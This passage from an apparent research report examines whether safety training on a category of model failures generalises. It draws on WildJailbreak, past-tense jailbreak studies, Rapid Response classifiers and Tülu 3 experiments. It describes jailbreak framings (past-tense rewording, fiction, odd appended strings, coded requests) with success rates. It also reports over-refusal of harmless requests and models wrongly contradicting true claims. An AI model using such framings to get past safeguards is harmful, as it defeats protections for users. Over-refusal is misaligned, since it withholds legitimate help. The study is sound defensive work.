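When a category shows that the rules are unclear or wrong, the developer should clarify them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote essays about an invented childhood. The developer could decide that the rule against claiming a life history shouldn't apply when a user asks for a personal essay, and these essays would no longer count as failures. The developer has to decide this before collecting any data, because the decision determines whether the desired response is a first-person essay or one that avoids inventing a childhood.

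## Does training on a category fix more than the examples it contains?

A developer who trains a model on a failure category wants it to handle prompts that were not in the training set. Suppose the category is "the user presents the request as fiction". After training, the developer can measure four outcomes:

- new members of the category: whether the model now refuses harmful fiction prompts that it hasn't seen;
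- related categories: whether it also refuses harmful requests presented as, say, a game or a piece of history;
- harmless look-alikes: whether it still writes ordinary stories;
- general ability: whether it is still as good at mathematics, coding and conversation.

A model that refused everything would get perfect scores on new members and related categories, so those scores mean little without the other two.

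### New members of the same category

Training on a category usually works well on new prompts of the same kind. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on 300,000 general examples and up to 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, its set of plain and disguised prompts. It tested each version on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts kept out of training, plain harmful requests from a public benchmark, and jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. Lower is better in every column.

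| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | New disguised harmful requests answered | Shared jailbreak templates that worked | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
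| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

The model trained on all four kinds answered 1.7% of the new disguised requests, compared with 71.0% for the model without safety examples. But the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the model may do worse on disguises that real users write.

Training on a much smaller set of examples fixed a narrower weakness. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025) found that leading 2024 models often answered harmful requests that a program had reworded as questions about the past. With 20 rewordings per request, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1% to 88%.

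They then tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. They split 100 harmful requests into two halves and paired 394 past-tense versions of one half with a one-sentence refusal. They mixed these with different numbers of ordinary conversations, trained the model on each mixture, and tested it on past-tense versions of the other half. To measure over-refusal, they used 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

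| Share of refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approximate) | Requests that got through in the past tense | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

A request counted as getting through if any of its 20 rewordings drew a harmful answer, so a rate of 0% means the judge found no harmful answer to about 1,000 new prompts. The prompts came from only 50 requests, so the true share of requests that get through could still be as high as 7%.

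Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from even fewer failures. They assumed that the developer had seen one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarised the strategy behind each example, in effect describing a category, and then wrote 1,000 variants of that example for other harmful requests.

They used the variants, together with harmless user queries, to train a classifier that blocks suspicious prompts before they reach the target model. They did not change the target models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). On new attacks that used the same strategies for different harmful requests, the success rate fell by 99.6% on average. At that rate, an attack that had worked half the time would work about once in 500 attempts. The number of variants mattered a great deal. Having a more capable model write them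 also improved the classifier, but not some of the other defences.

The evidence from Huang and colleagues is weaker and concerns wrong answers instead of safety failures. They trained two models on questions their search had found the models got wrong, mixed with questions the models had answered correctly, to keep them from forgetting what they could already do. During training, each model answered every question eight times and received a reward for each correct answer. Accuracy on a set of error-prone questions rose until the training set reached 150 to 200 examples. Beyond that, the gains shrank, and accuracy dropped slightly at the largest sizes. Huang and colleagues suspect that many near-identical failures pushed the model towards narrow patterns.

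Part of the gain may not come from the training. Most of the error-prone questions were ones the untrained model had got wrong, and a model that answers such questions again will get some right by chance. Huang and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the test questions out of the training data. Even if they did, their search generates many variants of one failing question by changing details such as names, so near-copies could have ended up in both sets.

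The most recent and broadest test comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that its AI agents had found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and jailbreaks. Each fix improved scores on the benchmarks the agents were working on. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one.

The best of these repair methods also worked on benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had withheld from the agents. This check matters because an agent that tries many methods and keeps the highest-scoring one may pick a method that only suits the test. The researchers also had the agents improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one. However, the result for withheld benchmarks covers only the best methods, so some of the others may have worked only on the tests the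 agents could see.

How much data a repair needs seems to depend on how broad the category is. A few hundred refusals were enough for "the request is a question about the past". WildJailbreak covers much more, including both plain requests and disguised ones that each combine several tactics. Training on 2,000 of its examples already helped considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to score above 95% on the average of two measures, the share of harmful prompts on which it stayed safe and the share of harmless prompts it answered.

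### Related categories

The past-tense failures are evidence that refusal training can generalise narrowly. Developers had trained these models to refuse harmful requests, and the models refused nearly all of them in the present tense. Putting each request into the past tense once was enough to get 57% of them past GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages but not to other tenses. The results for Somali and the West African languages suggest that it doesn't always carry over to other languages either.

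Even closely related categories can behave differently. Requests about the future got through less often than requests about the past, but the size of the difference depended on the model. GPT-4o's rates were 61% for the future and 88% for the past, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 5% and 53%. The tests of the retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo covered only the present and past tenses, so they don't show whether its 394 examples also helped with questions about the future.

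A defence against one kind of attack also does not necessarily help against another. The developers of R2D2, an open model, had trained it to resist attacks that append strings of odd characters to a request. When harmful requests were rephrased in the past tense, 98% still got through, although the model also answered 23% of direct requests. Strings of odd characters worked on 1% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 47% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the same judge, past-tense rephrasing worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had apparently fixed the known attack without making the model safer against past-tense requests, which were not yet a known attack.

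The WildJailbreak results show more transfer, but mostly from disguised prompts to plain ones. Training only on plain prompts nearly eliminated failures on plain requests, but the model still answered 57.5% of the disguised ones. Training only on disguised prompts cut failures on plain requests from 59.1% to 20.8%. A disguised prompt still contains a harmful request, so a model that learns to refuse it may also learn something about plain requests, whereas plain prompts contain no disguises to learn from.

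Training on all four kinds of example together cut the success rate of the shared jailbreak templates from 66.0% to 14.0%, although WildJailbreak didn't include the templates. They may not have been entirely new to the model, because people paste such templates into chatbots, and the researchers had collected the tactics in WildJailbreak from chatbot logs. Still, WildJailbreak did better than public safety data that included the template collection. The templates worked 27.3% of the time on a model the researchers had trained on that data.

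Peng and colleagues tested the defences on a variant of each attack strategy that they hadn't seen. For example, one strategy hides the request in a code, so the defences learned from two kinds of code and were tested on a third. The classifier reduced successful attacks by an average of 93.6% on these variants, compared with 99.6% on the original strategies. A variant that had worked half the time would still work about 3% of the time.

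The form of the defence matters. One of their other defences was a list of text patterns that a language model wrote to match the observed attacks. It was nearly as good as the classifier on the original strategies but got much worse on the variants, probably because it matched particular wording. The classifier presumably learned something closer to the strategy itself. But every variant in the test belongs to a strategy used to build the defences, so the 93.6% is weak evidence about completely new strategies. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models give some reason for caution, since they blocked 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% in the past tense.

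Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods also worked in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. A developer could therefore look for a repair on a small model and then apply the same method to a large one. These results are evidence that a training method transfers to new settings, but not that a repair aimed at one kind of failure also fixes another.

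### Harmless look-alikes

In the past-tense experiment, the retrained model's over-refusal depended heavily on the number of ordinary conversations in its training data. All four mixtures contained the same 394 refusals, but the model refused 6% of the borderline requests when trained with about 19,300 ordinary conversations and 61% when trained with only about 900. With 5% refusals in the mixture, the model resisted every past-tense attack in the test but refused 22 of the 100 borderline requests. With 2% refusals, it let 24% of the harmful requests through and refused 6% of the borderline ones. Llama 3 8B did worse on both measures, letting 27% through and refusing 19%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off further.

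The test also doesn't specifically check harmless questions about the past, which are the most relevant look-alikes. The borderline requests have the same topics as the harmful ones, but the category is defined by tense. A model trained to refuse questions about the past might start refusing harmless history questions, and the borderline requests wouldn't reveal it. The ordinary conversations probably include some questions about the past, which would help, but nobody chose them for that purpose.

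WildJailbreak deliberately includes harmless look-alikes, and they seem to matter more than the share of refusals in the training data. The model trained on all four kinds of example rarely refused disguised harmless requests, even though refusals made up about 20% of its training data. On a separate test of harmless questions with alarming words, it refused 8.8%, compared with 8.4% for the model trained without safety examples. The model trained only on harmful examples stayed safe on 99.8% of the disguised harmful prompts but answered only 45.6% of the harmless ones, for an averaged score of 72.7%. A model trained on the original general data failed on 60.4% of the disguised harmful prompts and still scored 69.0%.

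Adding the harmless examples also made the model safer against the shared templates. The templates' success rate fell from 36.7% to 14.0% for models trained on both plain and disguised harmful prompts, and from 44.3% to 16.0% for models trained only on disguised prompts. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful disguised prompts can learn to refuse anything written in that style, which wouldn't help it refuse templates in a different style. If half the disguised prompts are harmless, the model has to learn to respond to what the user is asking for. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the models trained with harmless examples also saw more safety data in total.

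Peng and colleagues report that their classifier barely increased refusals of ordinary queries. They had set its blocking threshold to keep refusals at the original level, so attacks succeeded less often because it sorted prompts more accurately, not because it blocked more of them. But the queries came from WildChat, the public chat log that also supplied harmless training examples, and the researchers suspect the result is partly due to the classifier adapting to this log. Moderation software had also removed inappropriate content from the queries, which probably left few that looked like attacks. A harmless puzzle in a secret code, for example, would better test a classifier that has learned to block coded requests.

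In an experiment by Murray and colleagues, the failure arose because a model had generalised too broadly. The training data for the open model Tülu 3 includes about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the answers correct the user. Tülu 3 learned to respond the same way to true claims, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

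The researchers trained new models with different numbers of these false-invention questions and of similar, correctly answered questions about true inventions. Removing false-invention questions reduced the false denials, as did adding true-invention questions. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so they kept the behaviour that the data was supposed to teach. Adding true-invention questions resembles LADDER's repair of image classifiers, which also used balanced examples to break a misleading link.

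The category contained only part of the cause, though. When the researchers left out all 11,000 prompts, false denials became less common in general, so the other prompts had also made the model more inclined to contradict people. Editing only the invention questions would have left that tendency in place.

A second experiment shows how such a repair might work by degrees. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with a stock phrase expressing hope that the answer is correct, because 93% of the matching training examples contain the phrase. When the researchers trained models on different mixtures of examples with and without the phrase, the models used it more or less often depending on the mixture. Models that never saw the phrase in this training never used it. A developer who adds a few good examples to many bad ones should therefore expect the failure to become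 less common but not disappear.

Both experiments covered only the stage of training in which a model imitates example answers. In Tülu 3, later stages of training strengthened some learned habits and weakened others in ways Murray and colleagues could not predict. A repair made early in training therefore needs to be tested again on the finished model.

### General ability

General ability held up in all the experiments that measured it. The model trained on all of WildJailbreak won 74.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 75.9% without safety examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. The models trained by Huang and colleagues kept their scores on randomly chosen questions from the original benchmarks, and Anthropic says that its agents' fixes didn't degrade capabilities. An input classifier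 avoids the risk of degrading the target model because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

These results are much less reassuring about local damage than about broad damage. In Tülu 3, about 250 false-invention questions, less than 0.03% of the training examples, made the model deny true facts, but only when a user asked about inventions in a certain way. Few general benchmarks would include enough such questions to show the problem. A model that had stopped writing crime stories could also keep its scores in mathematics and coding. A developer can therefore use general benchmarks to rule out severe forgetting, but still needs to test harmless prompts that resemble the category.

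### Data chosen by category or at random

None of these experiments on safety training compares examples chosen by category with the same number of failures chosen at random, so it is hard to tell whether the description helped or whether any set of failures would have done as well.

The WildJailbreak experiment comes closest to testing this. It probably trained one model on about 100,000 plain examples and another on about 100,000 disguised ones, since it drew 50,000 of each of four kinds, two plain and two disguised. On disguised harmful requests, the model trained on plain examples failed 57.5% of the time, and the one trained on disguised examples failed 2.5% of the time. Data that matched the failure clearly worked better. But the original model failed on 71.0% of disguised harmful requests, so a random sample of its failures would also have contained many of them, and training on that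 sample might have worked nearly as well.

Outside safety, Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiment and the robot navigation study both found that data targeted at a model's failures worked better than data chosen without regard to them. These results show that it helps to train on what a model gets wrong, but a developer could do that without describing the failures.

Xiao and Aranguri included a random control in their work on a safety failure, but they removed data instead of adding it. Removing the preference pairs that their ranking linked to the failure worked far better than removing the same number at random. Their ranking came from the model's internal activations, so the result doesn't show how well a written description would select the pairs.

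Training on randomly chosen failures should also work well. With the invented budget of 1,000 examples, a random draw from the failures in deployment would on average match the proportional rule's split. If all failures were equally bad, a developer with plenty of varied failures would gain little from sorting them first. Descriptions should help more when a category is rare, when its failures are especially harmful, or when the developer has only a few examples and must generate the rest, as in the work of Peng and colleagues.
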